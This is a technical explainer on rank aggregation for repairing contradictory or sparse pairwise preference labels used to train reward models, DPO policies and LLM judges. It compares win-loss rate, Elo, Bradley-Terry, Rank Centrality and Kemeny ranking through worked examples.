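# Rank aggregation for repairing noisy preference labels in language model training

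## Preference comparisons and how they contradict one another

Rank aggregation combines many separate judgments about a set of items into one ordering. Chess ratings, for example, turn the results of thousands of two-player games into one ranked list. In language model training, the items are responses to a prompt, and each judgment is a pairwise comparison, a label recording which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of a good answer.

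Many pairs of responses have no label, some labels are wrong, and some contradict each other. For example, one annotator may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so no ordering of the three responses fits all three labels. Repairing the labels means estimating a single ordering from them and then training on pairs taken from that ordering. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed a method of this kind, called REPAIR, in *Aligning with Logic*.

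### What a model learns from a pair

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, sampled several summaries of each Reddit post, sent pairs of them to hired labelers, and trained a reward model on the answers. A reward model reads one prompt and one response and outputs a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which each item has a score and the chance of winning depends on the difference of the two scores:

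P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. The loss for one pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), so training on a pair raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. Stiennon and colleagues then trained the policy, the language model that writes the responses, by reinforcement learning. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely while penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting model.

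Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. They begin with the same reinforcement learning objective and show that its optimal policy π ties the reward of a response y to the policy's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, π_ref is the starting model, β sets how strongly training holds the policy near π_ref, and Z(x) is a normalizing sum that depends only on the prompt. Z(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, leaving the Bradley-Terry loss with log-probability ratios in place of scores. Each pair trains the policy to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, both measured against the starting model.

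Training updates the policy more strongly on a pair when the policy's current ordering disagrees more with the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but if the label is wrong and the policy already orders the pair correctly, the rule gives the wrong label extra weight. The reward model's loss has the same form and the same weakness.

A judge is a language model that picks the better of two responses. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as a judge of summaries. Each prompt contains a source text, two summaries marked A and B, and the question of which is better overall. The judge reads both summaries at once and outputs a letter, without scoring either one.

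A reward model cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because no three scores satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The same is true of the implicit scores in DPO. If a reward model trains on such a loop, with one label per pair and no other data, its loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. Training a reward model or a DPO policy on contradictory labels therefore loses some of the information in them. A judge has no such constraint, so it may reproduce the contradictions in its verdicts.

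### Sparse labels and noisy labels

K responses to one prompt make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses make 6 pairs and nine make 36. Labels are sparse when most of those pairs have none, and noisy when some of the existing labels are wrong. On a fixed budget, collecting several labels per pair can reduce noise but leaves more pairs unlabeled. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. On pairs with several labels, the majority choice of three labelers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler.

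That gain of five points comes from cancelling random errors, which haste or a near-tie produces and a second opinion tends to correct, but systematic bias does not cancel. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who collected dialogue comparisons at the AI company Anthropic, observed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. More votes from the same workers would probably have confirmed the mistake. Length may also bias preferences. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for it, the rate at which people preferred their models' summaries to the reference summaries fell by about 5%. Because they worried that labelers' standards might shift with practice, they also repeated one type of comparison in most batches, and found the answers roughly constant.

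Wrong preference labels are hard to identify from outside. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied an independent reward model to common DPO datasets and found a non-negligible number of pairs in which the rejected response scored higher. The paper describes these pairs as potentially misaligned. But the reward model is itself trained on preference labels, so a mismatch alone does not show whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

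### Cycles, orders and three kinds of consistency

In a preference graph, each response is a point and each label is an arrow from the preferred response to the other. A cycle is a closed loop of arrows. If the graph has no cycle, at least one ordering agrees with every arrow. A total order ranks every pair of responses, while a partial order leaves some pairs unranked. If annotators prefer A to B and A to C, and nobody compares B with C, the labels support only a partial order with A on top.

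Cycles reveal only some labeling errors. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and an annotator labels all three pairs with one mistake. A mistake on A against C creates a cycle. A mistake on A against B gives B over A, B over C and A over C, which is a consistent but wrong ordering. A mistake on B against C also creates no cycle. Systematic bias is even harder to detect from cycles, because an annotator who always picks the longer response produces a consistent ordering by length.

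Careless labels give themselves away more readily as the number of responses grows. Three pairs allow 8 combinations of labels, and 6 of those are orderings. Five responses allow 1,024 combinations, of which only 120 are orderings. (Liu and colleagues give the total for K items as 2^K, which for four items would be 16, fewer than the 24 possible orderings. The exponent should be the number of pairs.)

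Liu and colleagues test judges for three properties:

- Transitivity is the property that preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. A judge that picks summary A over B, B over C, and C over A violates it.
- Commutativity is the property that a judgment does not change when the two responses swap places. A judge violates it by picking A when A comes first and B when B comes first.
- Negation invariance is the property that asking which response is worse gives the reverse of asking which is better. A judge violates it by naming A as the more coherent summary and then, in answer to the opposite question, naming A as the less coherent one.

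A judge can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a judge might always pick the response shown first. If it sees every pair once, with the responses in the order they appear on some list, its answers are transitive because they reproduce the list's order.

Human training labels mostly test only transitivity, since a typical pair is labeled once, in one order, under one question. The data of Bai and colleagues also involve negation, because workers chose the more helpful response in one task and the more harmful response in another. Turning a "more harmful" label into a preference for the other response assumes that people are negation invariant.

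### Repair in three steps

A repair method first estimates an ordering of the responses from all the labels on a prompt. It then discards or reverses the labels that conflict with the ordering. Finally, it uses the ordering to produce a new set of pairs, which may include pairs that nobody compared.

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and annotators have labelled all six pairs correctly except one, where they put D over A. That label creates several cycles, such as A over B, B over D, D over A. Liu and colleagues estimate the ordering by win-loss rate, which is an item's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of its comparisons. A and B each win two of their three comparisons, for a rate of +1/3, while C and D each win one, for a rate of −1/3. The estimated ordering therefore ties A and B at the top and C and D below them. Repairing the labels to match this ordering reverses the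 wrong label and keeps A over C, B over C and B over D. It also loses the correct labels A over B and C over D because those pairs are tied, which leaves four pairs, all correctly labelled.

On sparse data, the same procedure adds pairs. If the labels are A over B and B over C, the win-loss rates are +1, 0 and −1, and the new set includes A over C. The added pair is inferred from the two original labels, so it is only as reliable as they are and adds no new evidence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports a related problem. Pairs drawn from the same few responses were so correlated that a reward model overfitted in a single pass over the shuffled data. The team had to process all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example.

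### Which datasets repair can reach

Repair within a prompt needs at least three responses linked by comparisons. With only two, the only possible contradiction is annotators disagreeing about that pair, which a majority vote can resolve. Comparisons on other prompts don't help because they rank different responses. Even three responses may not be enough. If their comparisons form a cycle, each response has one win and one loss, so all the win-loss rates are zero and the method can only drop all three labels.

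Several of the best-known datasets don't meet this condition. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, workers see two responses at each turn and continue the conversation with one of them. A conversation typically includes about four comparisons, but each has its own context, so no context has more than one pair. Binarized UltraFeedback doesn't meet the condition either. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how its builders started with four completions per prompt but kept only the highest-scored one and a random one of the other three, which left about 61,100 training pairs.

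Extra annotators do not change this, because a cycle needs at least three pairs from the same prompt. One dataset in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has three to five people rating each response pair, with only two responses per prompt. That is useful for measuring disagreement but not for ranking. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has four annotations for each of 10,461 pairs, spread over 5,323 prompts, an average of just under two pairs per prompt.

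Other datasets have enough responses but contain no contradictions. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at once, so the pairs from any one ranking agree with each other. In the full UltraFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4 gives each of four completions a numerical score on four criteria, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). Comparisons of average scores cannot form a cycle. GPT-4 also scores the four completions together, partly to keep its standards consistent, according to the dataset's original paper, *UltraFeedback* (2023). The training mixture in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) draws 340,025 pairs from UltraFeedback, more than five times as many as the binarized set contains, but pairs that follow the scores cannot form cycles either.

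*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses two datasets of human-written answers, with several answers per prompt. The StackExchange answers have scores, so the same applies to them as to UltraFeedback. This is probably also true of SHP, whose comparisons between Reddit answers reflect community votes. These rankings and scores may still be wrong, but aggregation could expose the errors only if someone collected a second, independent ranking of the same responses.

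A newer design links responses across pairs but leaves nothing to repair. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) presents 5,386 pairs on 2,243 prompts. About 96% of the prompts have exactly one accepted response, usually paired with each of two or three rejected ones. The comparison graph for such a prompt is a star, with every arrow pointing from the accepted response to a rejected one, so it has no cycles. The accepted response gets a win-loss rate of +1 and every rejected response gets −1, so repair leaves these pairs unchanged.

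The comparisons in Summarize from Feedback, the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, could contradict one another because labelers judged pairs of summaries one at a time and nothing forced their separate answers to agree. The summaries of each post came from several models. Liu and colleagues took roughly 14,800 comparisons from the dataset and count an average of 6.29 per instance. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, has at least five language models judge every pair among the selected responses to a prompt. Its comparison graph is the densest of any of these datasets, although its labels come from models rather than people.

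Liu and colleagues hypothesize that contradictory annotations contribute to the inconsistency of the models trained on them. If they are right, a judge trained on repaired labels should contradict itself less. But it could become more consistent while moving away from what people prefer, since even an annotator who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent. An evaluation of repair therefore needs to test whether it makes the trained model more consistent and how it affects human agreement, the share of the model's pairwise judgments that match the human label.

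## Methods that turn comparisons into an ordering

Aggregation methods that agree on easy data can disagree when labels are few or contradictory. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable requirements (cited in *Rank Centrality*, Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012), so anyone choosing a method has to decide which mistakes to accept.

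Five labels on four responses are enough to show how the methods differ: A over B, B over C, C over A, A over D, and B over D. Nobody compared C with D. The first three labels form a cycle, so if the responses have a true order, at least one of those labels is wrong.

### Win-loss rate, Copeland and Borda

For an item i with W_i wins and L_i losses, the win-loss rate is

r_i = (W_i − L_i) / (W_i + L_i).

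A response's rate is its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons, and ranges from −1 to +1. A and B each have two wins and one loss, for a rate of 1/3. C has one win and one loss, for a rate of 0, and D has two losses, for a rate of −1. A and B therefore tie for first, followed by C and then D. The computation takes one pass through the labels and a sort. If annotators may also answer "equally good", each such answer can count as half a win and half a loss for both responses, which pulls their rates toward zero.

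An item's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats by majority minus the number it loses to. In the example, where each compared pair has one label, the scores are +1, +1, 0 and −2, which give the same order as the win-loss rate. The two methods can give different results when pairs have repeated labels, because the Copeland score counts opponents instead of labels. Suppose three annotators compare A with each of three rivals, and A wins 3–0 against the first but loses 1–2 to each of the others. A then has five wins and four losses, so its win-loss rate is +1/9, but its Copeland score is −1.

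Copeland scoring also favors items that annotators compare often. A response with three wins and one loss against different rivals scores +2, while a response with one win and no losses scores +1. The win-loss rate reverses the order, giving them +1/2 and +1. Neither ordering is clearly right, because a single comparison is weak evidence of a response's quality.

In the Borda count, each voter ranks every item and gives each one a point for every item ranked below it, so an item's total is its number of pairwise wins across all voters. When some pairs are missing, the nearest equivalent is the share of comparisons an item wins. The win-loss rate is twice that share minus one, so both give the same order.

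Dividing an item's total score by its number of comparisons matters when the data is sparse, meaning that many pairs were never compared. Gienapp, Fröbe and colleagues (2022) rank search results from a model's pairwise judgments in *Sparse Pairwise Re-ranking with Pre-trained Transformers*. One of their methods adds up the preference probabilities for each document and enters zero for every missing comparison. A document that appears in more comparisons can therefore score higher just because more probabilities are added to its total.

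Liu and colleagues chose the win-loss rate for REPAIR because it is simple, handles sparse data, and does not depend on the order of the comparisons. Its main weakness is that it ignores how strong each opponent is. Liu and colleagues give an example in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to D, so the rates are +1, 0, 0 and −1. The method ties B and C, even though an annotator compared them directly and nothing contradicts the label.

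### Elo

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, gives every item the same starting rating and then moves points from the loser to the winner after each comparison. For a comparison between A and B, the rating R_A changes as follows:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

new R_A = R_A + k (S_A − E_A).

E_A is the expected result given the current ratings. S_A is the actual result: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a tie. The constant k sets the step size. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Beating a higher-rated item earns more points because the expected result was lower.

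With k = 32 and starting ratings of 1500, processing the five labels in the order listed above gives ratings of 1516.0 for B, 1514.6 for A, 1500.8 for C and 1468.7 for D. Processing them in reverse gives 1516.1 for A, 1514.5 for B, 1500.7 for C and 1468.7 for D, so the top two responses swap places.

This dependence on sequence makes sense in chess, where players improve or decline and recent games carry more information. A fixed set of preference labels has no meaningful sequence, as Liu and colleagues point out. They give the example of a "star", with only the labels A over B and A over C. If A beats B first, B falls to 1484.0. A is then rated above C when it beats C, so C loses fewer points than B did and ends at 1484.7. Elo therefore ranks C above B, but it would rank B above C if the sequence were reversed.

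Liu and colleagues credit Elo with using indirect comparisons, but a single pass through the labels does this unreliably. Suppose the labels are A over B, B over C, and C over D, and the program processes B over C first, then A over B, then C over D. B finishes at 1499.3 and C at 1500.7, so Elo ranks C above B even though no other label contradicts B over C.

Elo ratings depend on the order in which comparisons are processed. Averaging over random orders reduces this dependence, as does making many passes with shrinking steps. Each Elo update is a small step that increases the Bradley-Terry likelihood of one comparison, so such passes approach the Bradley-Terry fit where a finite one exists. One pass requires one update per label.

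### Bradley-Terry by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood fits all the scores at once by finding the values that make the observed labels most probable. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, replaces each score s_i with a strength π_i = e^(s_i), so that

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, the log-likelihood is

Σ_ij w_ij log [π_i / (π_i + π_j)].

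Setting its derivative to zero and rearranging gives one condition per item:

Σ_j w_ij = Σ_j (w_ij + w_ji) π_i / (π_i + π_j).

The left side is the number of comparisons that item i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. The fit therefore depends only on each item's number of wins and on which items it was compared with. If annotators compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the items by their number of wins, just as the win-loss rate does, but the two orderings can differ if annotators compare some pairs more often than others.

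The equations usually have no closed-form solution. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed in 1929 to start from any positive strengths and repeat the update

π_i ← Σ_j w_ij / Σ_j [(w_ij + w_ji) / (π_i + π_j)].

Newman rearranges the same condition into a different update,

π_i ← Σ_j [w_ij π_j / (π_i + π_j)] / Σ_j [w_ji / (π_i + π_j)],

and proves that it reaches the same solution. In some of his tests it was over a hundred times faster. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also describes Zermelo's version as slow in practice and suggests Newman's as a more efficient alternative. Each of Newman's iterations takes time proportional to the number of comparisons. The difference hardly matters for repair, which fits only a few responses at a time. On problems that small, Newman notes, the standard Newton's method is typically the fastest,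 although its time per iteration grows with the cube of the number of items.

A finite solution exists only if the preference graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every item to every other. The five-label example fails this condition because D never wins. If Newman's update starts with all strengths equal to 1 and updates D first, the numerator is zero, so D's strength falls to 0 and its score to minus infinity. In A's update, the win over B contributes 1/2 to the numerator, the win over D contributes nothing, and the loss to C contributes 1/2 to the denominator, so A's strength stays at 1. The strengths of B and C also stay at 1. The method ties A, B and C and puts D infinitely far below them. A and B gain nothing from beating D, because the fitted model gives every other item a probability of 1 of beating D.

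This seriously limits the use of plain maximum likelihood on preference data, because labels that don't contradict one another are never strongly connected and so have no finite solution. Newman solves this by adding a prior, an assumption about the scores made before any labels arrive. This prior has the same effect as giving each item one win and one loss against an imaginary average opponent. With it, A and B both score 0.35, C scores 0.18 and D scores −0.93. D now has some chance of winning, so A and B get some credit for beating it. The scores give the same order as the win-loss rate.

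With Newman's prior, Bradley-Terry gives B and C equal scores when the labels are A over B and A over C. Swapping the names B and C leaves these labels unchanged, and the best fit is unique, so B and C must tie. A scores 0.90, and B and C each score −0.43. Liu and colleagues object that Bradley-Terry struggles to produce ties, and they say these labels give B and C slightly different scores. That can happen without a prior, because the likelihood then approaches its maximum as A's lead over both grows without limit, and the labels do not determine the gap between B and C. Any gap then comes from the software, for example from random starting values or stopping the optimization early.

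The objection therefore applies to an implementation rather than to the model, but the risk is still a practical one. If a program turned every difference in score into a training label, numerical error would create a preference between B and C. Treating scores within a small tolerance as tied prevents this.

If annotators can declare ties, the simplest approach is to count each tie as half a win for each response. Newman also covers an extension of the model that gives ties their own probability. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) introduces a family of ranking scores that extends Bradley-Terry and Rank Centrality to answers such as ties.

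### Rank Centrality

Negahban and colleagues score items with a random walk on the preference graph. The walker tends to move from an item to the items that beat it, so it spends more time at strong ones. Let y_ij be the share of comparisons between i and j that j won. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) gives the probability of moving from i to j as

P_ij = y_ij / d,

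where d is a constant large enough to keep all the probabilities valid, such as the largest number of opponents any item has. With the remaining probability the walker stays where it is. An item's score is the fraction of time the walker spends there in the long run.

Suppose items have Bradley-Terry strengths w_i, and annotators compare each pair so often that y_ij equals w_j / (w_i + w_j). If the walker is at each item in proportion to its strength, the flow from i to j is w_i w_j / [d (w_i + w_j)]. The flow from j to i is the same, so the proportions never change. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) explains that these are the only stable proportions when the comparisons connect all the items, so the walk recovers the strengths. To compute the strengths, a program starts with equal proportions and applies the moves repeatedly until the proportions settle. Each step takes time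 proportional to the number of compared pairs. A tied label gives each direction a share of 1/2.

In the five-label example, d is 3 and the walker starts at each response with probability 1/4. After one step the probabilities are 1/3 for A and B, 1/4 for C and 1/12 for D. After two steps they are 13/36, 12/36, 10/36 and 1/36. In the long run they are 1/3 for each of A, B and C and 0 for D, because the walker eventually leaves D and never returns. This matches the result for Bradley-Terry without a prior. A program that stopped after two steps would report the order A, B, C, D instead of a tie among A, B and C.

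Rank Centrality needs adjustment when each pair has only one label. Every share is then 0 or 1, so the walker can never move back from a winner to the item it beat. In the chain A over B, B over C, C over D, the walker ends up at A and stays there, so B, C and D all tie at zero. One fix is to add an imaginary win in each direction to every compared pair, which changes the shares to 2/3 and 1/3. Each response in the chain then scores twice as much as the next one down, which restores the full order. In the five-label example, the fix gives A, B and C 2/7 each and D 1/7. Gienapp and colleagues use PageRank, a related method that lets the walker occasionally jump to a random item so that it cannot get stuck.

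Unlike the win-loss rate, Rank Centrality gives more credit for beating a strong opponent, which can also spread the effect of a wrong label. In the earlier example, the true order is A, B, C, D, and annotators label all six pairs correctly except for putting D over A. The long-run shares are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.2 for D. The false win over A, the strongest response, lifts D above C, even though annotators correctly put C over D. Adding imaginary wins narrows the gap but does not restore the right order. The win-loss rate does less damage here because it ties C with D instead of reversing them.

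### Kemeny ranking and the feedback arc set

Kemeny ranking looks for the total order that contradicts the fewest labels. It minimizes

Σ w_ji over all pairs in which the order places i above j.

The contradicted labels are the arrows that point backward in the chosen order. Removing them leaves a graph without cycles, so they form a feedback arc set. Finding a Kemeny ranking is therefore equivalent to finding the smallest feedback arc set, or the one with the least total weight if arrows represent different numbers of votes.

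The order that contradicts the fewest labels is the maximum-likelihood estimate if each label is wrong independently with the same probability p, below 1/2. Under an order that contradicts m of M labels, the probability of those labels is p^m (1 − p)^(M − m), which is highest when m is smallest. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites the corresponding result for complete rankings, that Kemeny ranking is the maximum-likelihood estimate under the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it orders differently from the true one.

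In the five-label example, any order must contradict at least one label because of the cycle. Four orders contradict exactly one:

- B, C, A, D contradicts A over B.
- C, A, B, D contradicts B over C.
- A, B, C, D contradicts C over A.
- A, B, D, C also contradicts C over A.

All four best orders place A and B above D, but they disagree about every other pair. A cautious repair would keep only the two pairs on which they all agree. A program that returns the first best order it finds would instead produce six pairs, with no indication of how arbitrary the choice was.

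In the six-label case, where the only error is a label that wrongly prefers D to A, Kemeny ranking recovers the true order A, B, C, D. That order contradicts only the wrong label, while every other order contradicts at least two labels. The win-loss rate ties A with B and C with D. Bradley-Terry produces the same ties because annotators compared each pair exactly once.

Finding the best order is NP-hard, and the computing time of every known algorithm for it grows very rapidly on the hardest large graphs. This matters less for repair, which ranks the responses to one prompt at a time. A computer can check all 362,880 possible orders of nine responses. For larger sets, a program can find the best order of each subset by adding one response to the best orders of smaller subsets. Sixteen responses have about 21 trillion orders but only 65,536 subsets.

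Large graphs, and training loops that aggregate labels continually, call for something faster. Peter Eades and colleagues published a greedy method in 1993, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, adapt to weighted labels. It works as follows:

1. Find any sink, an item with no wins among the items still in the graph. Place it at the back of the order, ahead of earlier sinks, and remove it. Repeat until there are no sinks.
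2. Find any source, an item with no losses among the remaining items. Place it at the front, behind earlier sources, and remove it. Repeat until there are no sources.
3. If items remain, take the one with the largest number of wins minus losses among them. Place it next in the front part of the order, remove it, and return to step 1.
4. Once the graph is empty, join the front and back parts and delete every label that points backward.

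*Hierarchical self-organization of non-cooperating individuals* (2013) describes a version that removes sources before sinks and runs in time proportional to the number of arrows. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (2026) also describes it as linear-time and says it performs well in practice. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use a slightly slower implementation, and report that it takes less than a millisecond for up to eight responses. This is negligible because a language model needs seconds to compare the responses.

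In the five-label example, D is a sink and is placed last. A, B and C then form a cycle in which each has one win and one loss, so the method has to break a three-way tie. Choosing A first gives the order A, B, C, D and deletes the label C over A. Choosing B first deletes A over B, and choosing C first deletes B over C. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, which label it deletes depends on how the responses are named.

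A tie can also lead the greedy method to a worse order. In the six-label case, A and B both have two wins and one loss. Starting with A produces the true order and deletes one label, but starting with B leaves a cycle among A, C and D, and the final order contradicts two labels.

After deleting labels, Hu and colleagues rank each item by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows, and break ties alphabetically. If the program has deleted C over A, A reaches three items, B reaches two, and C and D reach none, so C ranks above D because of its name. Liu, Zhang and colleagues instead use wins minus losses in the cleaned graph. A, B, C and D then score +2, +1, −1 and −2, and C ranks above D because it has fewer losses. In both cases, no remaining chain of labels supports C over D. Neither method adds an arrow for a tie between responses.

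### Reading pairs off the ordering

To get training pairs, a repair method compares the positions of every two responses in the estimated order. The win-loss order for the five-label example ties A and B, then places C, then D. It yields these pairs:

| Pair | Original label | Result of repair |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A over B | Dropped because of the tie |
| B and C | B over C | Kept |
| A and C | C over A | Reversed to A over C |
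| A and D | A over D | Kept |
| B and D | B over D | Kept |
| C and D | None | C over D, newly inferred |

Repair keeps three labels, drops one, reverses one and adds one inferred label, leaving five pairs with no cycle. But these pairs are not necessarily more accurate than the originals. Suppose exactly one of the five original labels is wrong. The true order must then be one of the four Kemeny orders. All the repaired pairs are right if the true order is A, B, C, D. One is wrong if it is B, C, A, D or A, B, D, C, and two are wrong if it is C, A, B, D. If the four orders are equally likely, the repaired set contains one error on average, the same as the original set.

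The inferred pair C over D depends on a label that repair has just reversed. Two chains of original labels lead from C to D, one through A and the other through A and then B, and both begin with C over A. C still ranks above D because its score includes that reversed win. A stricter method would infer a pair only if it follows from a chain of labels that repair left unchanged.

Unconnected labels cause a similar problem. If annotators provide only A over B and C over D, the win-loss rates tie A with C at +1 and B with D at −1. Reading off every pair from the resulting order adds A over D and C over B, although nobody has compared A or B with C or D. Liu and colleagues state that REPAIR makes no comparison when the relationship between two items is unknown. Following that rule requires checking which responses the labels connect, because the win-loss rates alone don't show this.

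### How aggregation can reverse correct labels

The win-loss rate can damage labels even when they are all correct. Suppose there are six responses, two strong (S1 and S2), two middling (P and Q) and two weak (W1 and W2). Annotators give five correct and consistent labels: S1 over P, S2 over P, P over Q, Q over W1 and Q over W2.

P has one win and two losses, for a rate of −1/3. Q has two wins and one loss, for a rate of +1/3. The method ranks Q above P and reverses the correct label between them, because it does not take into account that P lost to the two strongest responses and Q beat the two weakest. Of the 13 pairs that the ordering yields, four keep their original labels, eight are new and correct, and one has the reversed label, which is the only error in a training set that had none before repair.

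The ordering is wrong because the comparisons are sparse. If annotators had correctly labeled all 15 pairs, every response would have been compared with every other, and the win-loss rate would have recovered the true order. The method can make this mistake when comparisons are sparse, although Liu and colleagues list good performance on sparse comparisons among its advantages.

The following table shows how the methods handle this case, the chain (A over B, B over C, C over D), and the star (A over B, A over C). Each pair has one label.

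| Method | B and C in the chain | B and C in the star | Correct label P over Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-loss rate or Copeland | Tied | Tied | Reversed |
| Elo, one pass with k = 32 | Depends on sequence | Depends on sequence | Reversed in any sequence |
| Bradley-Terry with Newman's prior | B over C | Tied | Reversed |
| Rank Centrality with imaginary wins | B over C | Tied | Kept |
| Kemeny ranking or the greedy method | B over C | Arbitrary order | Kept |

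The strength of the prior in the Bradley-Terry model can decide whether repair preserves a correct label. Newman's prior pulls the scores together, so the estimates for P's opponents are too low and the estimates for Q's are too high. P then scores −0.13 and Q scores +0.13. P ranks above Q if each response receives less than half a win and half a loss against the imaginary opponent, and the two tie at exactly half.

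The greedy method keeps P over Q because it removes sinks and sources before comparing wins with losses. It removes W1 and W2 first, which leaves Q with no wins, so it then places Q below P. In one passage, Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe a simpler procedure that sorts all the responses once by wins minus losses and removes the labels that point backward. P would score −1 and Q +1, so this procedure would delete P over Q even though the label is not part of any cycle. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the full procedure of Eades and colleagues, which keeps the label.

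A greedy method that Gienapp and colleagues test falls between the two. It repeatedly removes the item with the largest difference between preferences for and against it, then updates the differences for the remaining items, but it does not remove sinks first. S1, S2 and Q all start with a difference of +1. If the method breaks the tie in favor of Q, it places Q above P and contradicts the correct label.

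With any method, a repair program can keep every label that lies on no cycle and use the estimated order only to settle the rest. This is a safeguard for labels that are not part of any contradiction. In the five-label example, it keeps A over D and B over D. In the six-response example, it keeps all the original labels. It cannot catch wrong labels that lie on no cycle, but the ordering would provide no direct evidence against them either.

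### Expanding one ranking into many pairs

Repair often increases the number of pairs. In the main REPAIR dataset, Liu and colleagues roughly doubled the number of comparisons to 30,900, or 13.2 per instance. The additional pairs come from the same prompts and human judgments.

Expansion can also multiply errors. Suppose eight labels rank nine responses in a chain, with R1 over R2, R2 over R3, and so on to R8 over R9. The full order gives 36 pairs, 28 of them inferred. If the true order is R6, R7, R8, R9, R1, R2, R3, R4, R5, then only the label R5 over R6 is wrong. But that label places all of R1 to R5 above all of R6 to R9, so 20 of the 36 pairs are wrong. The error rate rises from one in eight to more than half, which is the worst case for a single wrong label in such a chain. Because the chain has no cycle, aggregation finds no contradiction that would reveal the error.

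The training loss counts these 20 wrong pairs as 20 separate pieces of evidence. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that comparisons are independent once the scores are fixed, as Negahban and colleagues state. Pairs from one ranking are not independent, because they all depend on the same few positions. If R1 is in the wrong place, many of its eight pairs are wrong at once, and their errors do not average out.

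Ouyang and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in 2022, when the reward model for InstructGPT overfit. They had shuffled the pairs, so each response in a ranking of K could appear in as many as K − 1 separate updates. Processing a prompt's pairs together and averaging the loss over them avoided these repeated updates. It also saved computation, because the reward model needed to score each response only once. The finding concerns one generation of reward models, so it does not show how much a current model would overfit.

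Averaging also stops prompts with many responses from dominating training. A full ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs and a ranking of three produces three, so without weighting the first prompt has twelve times as much influence. A judge can use the same weighting, but it cannot save computation in the same way because it reads both responses together, so every pair requires a separate pass through the model.

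## What theory says can be recovered from few and noisy comparisons

An aggregated ordering can contain fewer or more errors than the labels behind it, depending on how labelers make mistakes and how many labels they provide. Statisticians study this by assuming a true ordering, specifying how labels depart from it, and proving how many labels a method needs to recover an ordering close to the true one.

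### Three models of labeling errors

The simplest model flips each label independently with a fixed probability p, below 1/2. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, analyze this model when every pair is labeled only once. Under this model, the best response is as likely to lose to the worst as to the second best. That is implausible for text, since annotators disagree more about two good summaries than about a good one and a bad one.

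Bradley-Terry noise avoids this problem because the error rate falls as the ratio between two items' strengths grows. If A, B and C have strengths of 9, 3 and 1, labels reverse the true order 25% of the time for A and B and for B and C, but 10% of the time for A and C. However, the model assumes more than an ordering, since the strengths must determine every win probability.

The Mallows model generates whole rankings instead of separate labels. The probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−βd), where d is the number of pairs it orders differently from the true ranking and a larger β means a more careful labeler. Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, point out that the flip model becomes the Mallows model if one keeps only the sets of labels that contain no cycle. For example, if each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, the three labels comparing three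 responses are all correct 72.9% of the time, but 80.1% of the time among sets without a cycle. The Mallows model suits labelers who rank several responses at once, as those of Ouyang and colleagues did.

All three models assume a single true ordering. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) drops that assumption and ranks items by their probability of beating a randomly chosen item. This gives the true order if the labels follow the flip model or Bradley-Terry, and otherwise still defines an order to estimate, though not necessarily one that any labeler holds.

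### Why the comparisons must connect the responses

If no chain of comparisons links two groups of responses, the labels contain no information about how the groups rank against each other. A single comparison between the groups is enough to connect them, but the ranking of every pair with one response from each group then depends on that one label, as in the earlier chain of nine responses.

When pairs are chosen at random, the number of labels needed to connect n items through comparisons grows as n log n, as Negahban and colleagues note. Shah and Wainwright calculate that if the average number of labels per pair is below (log n)/(2n), the expected number of items that are never compared is at least √n.

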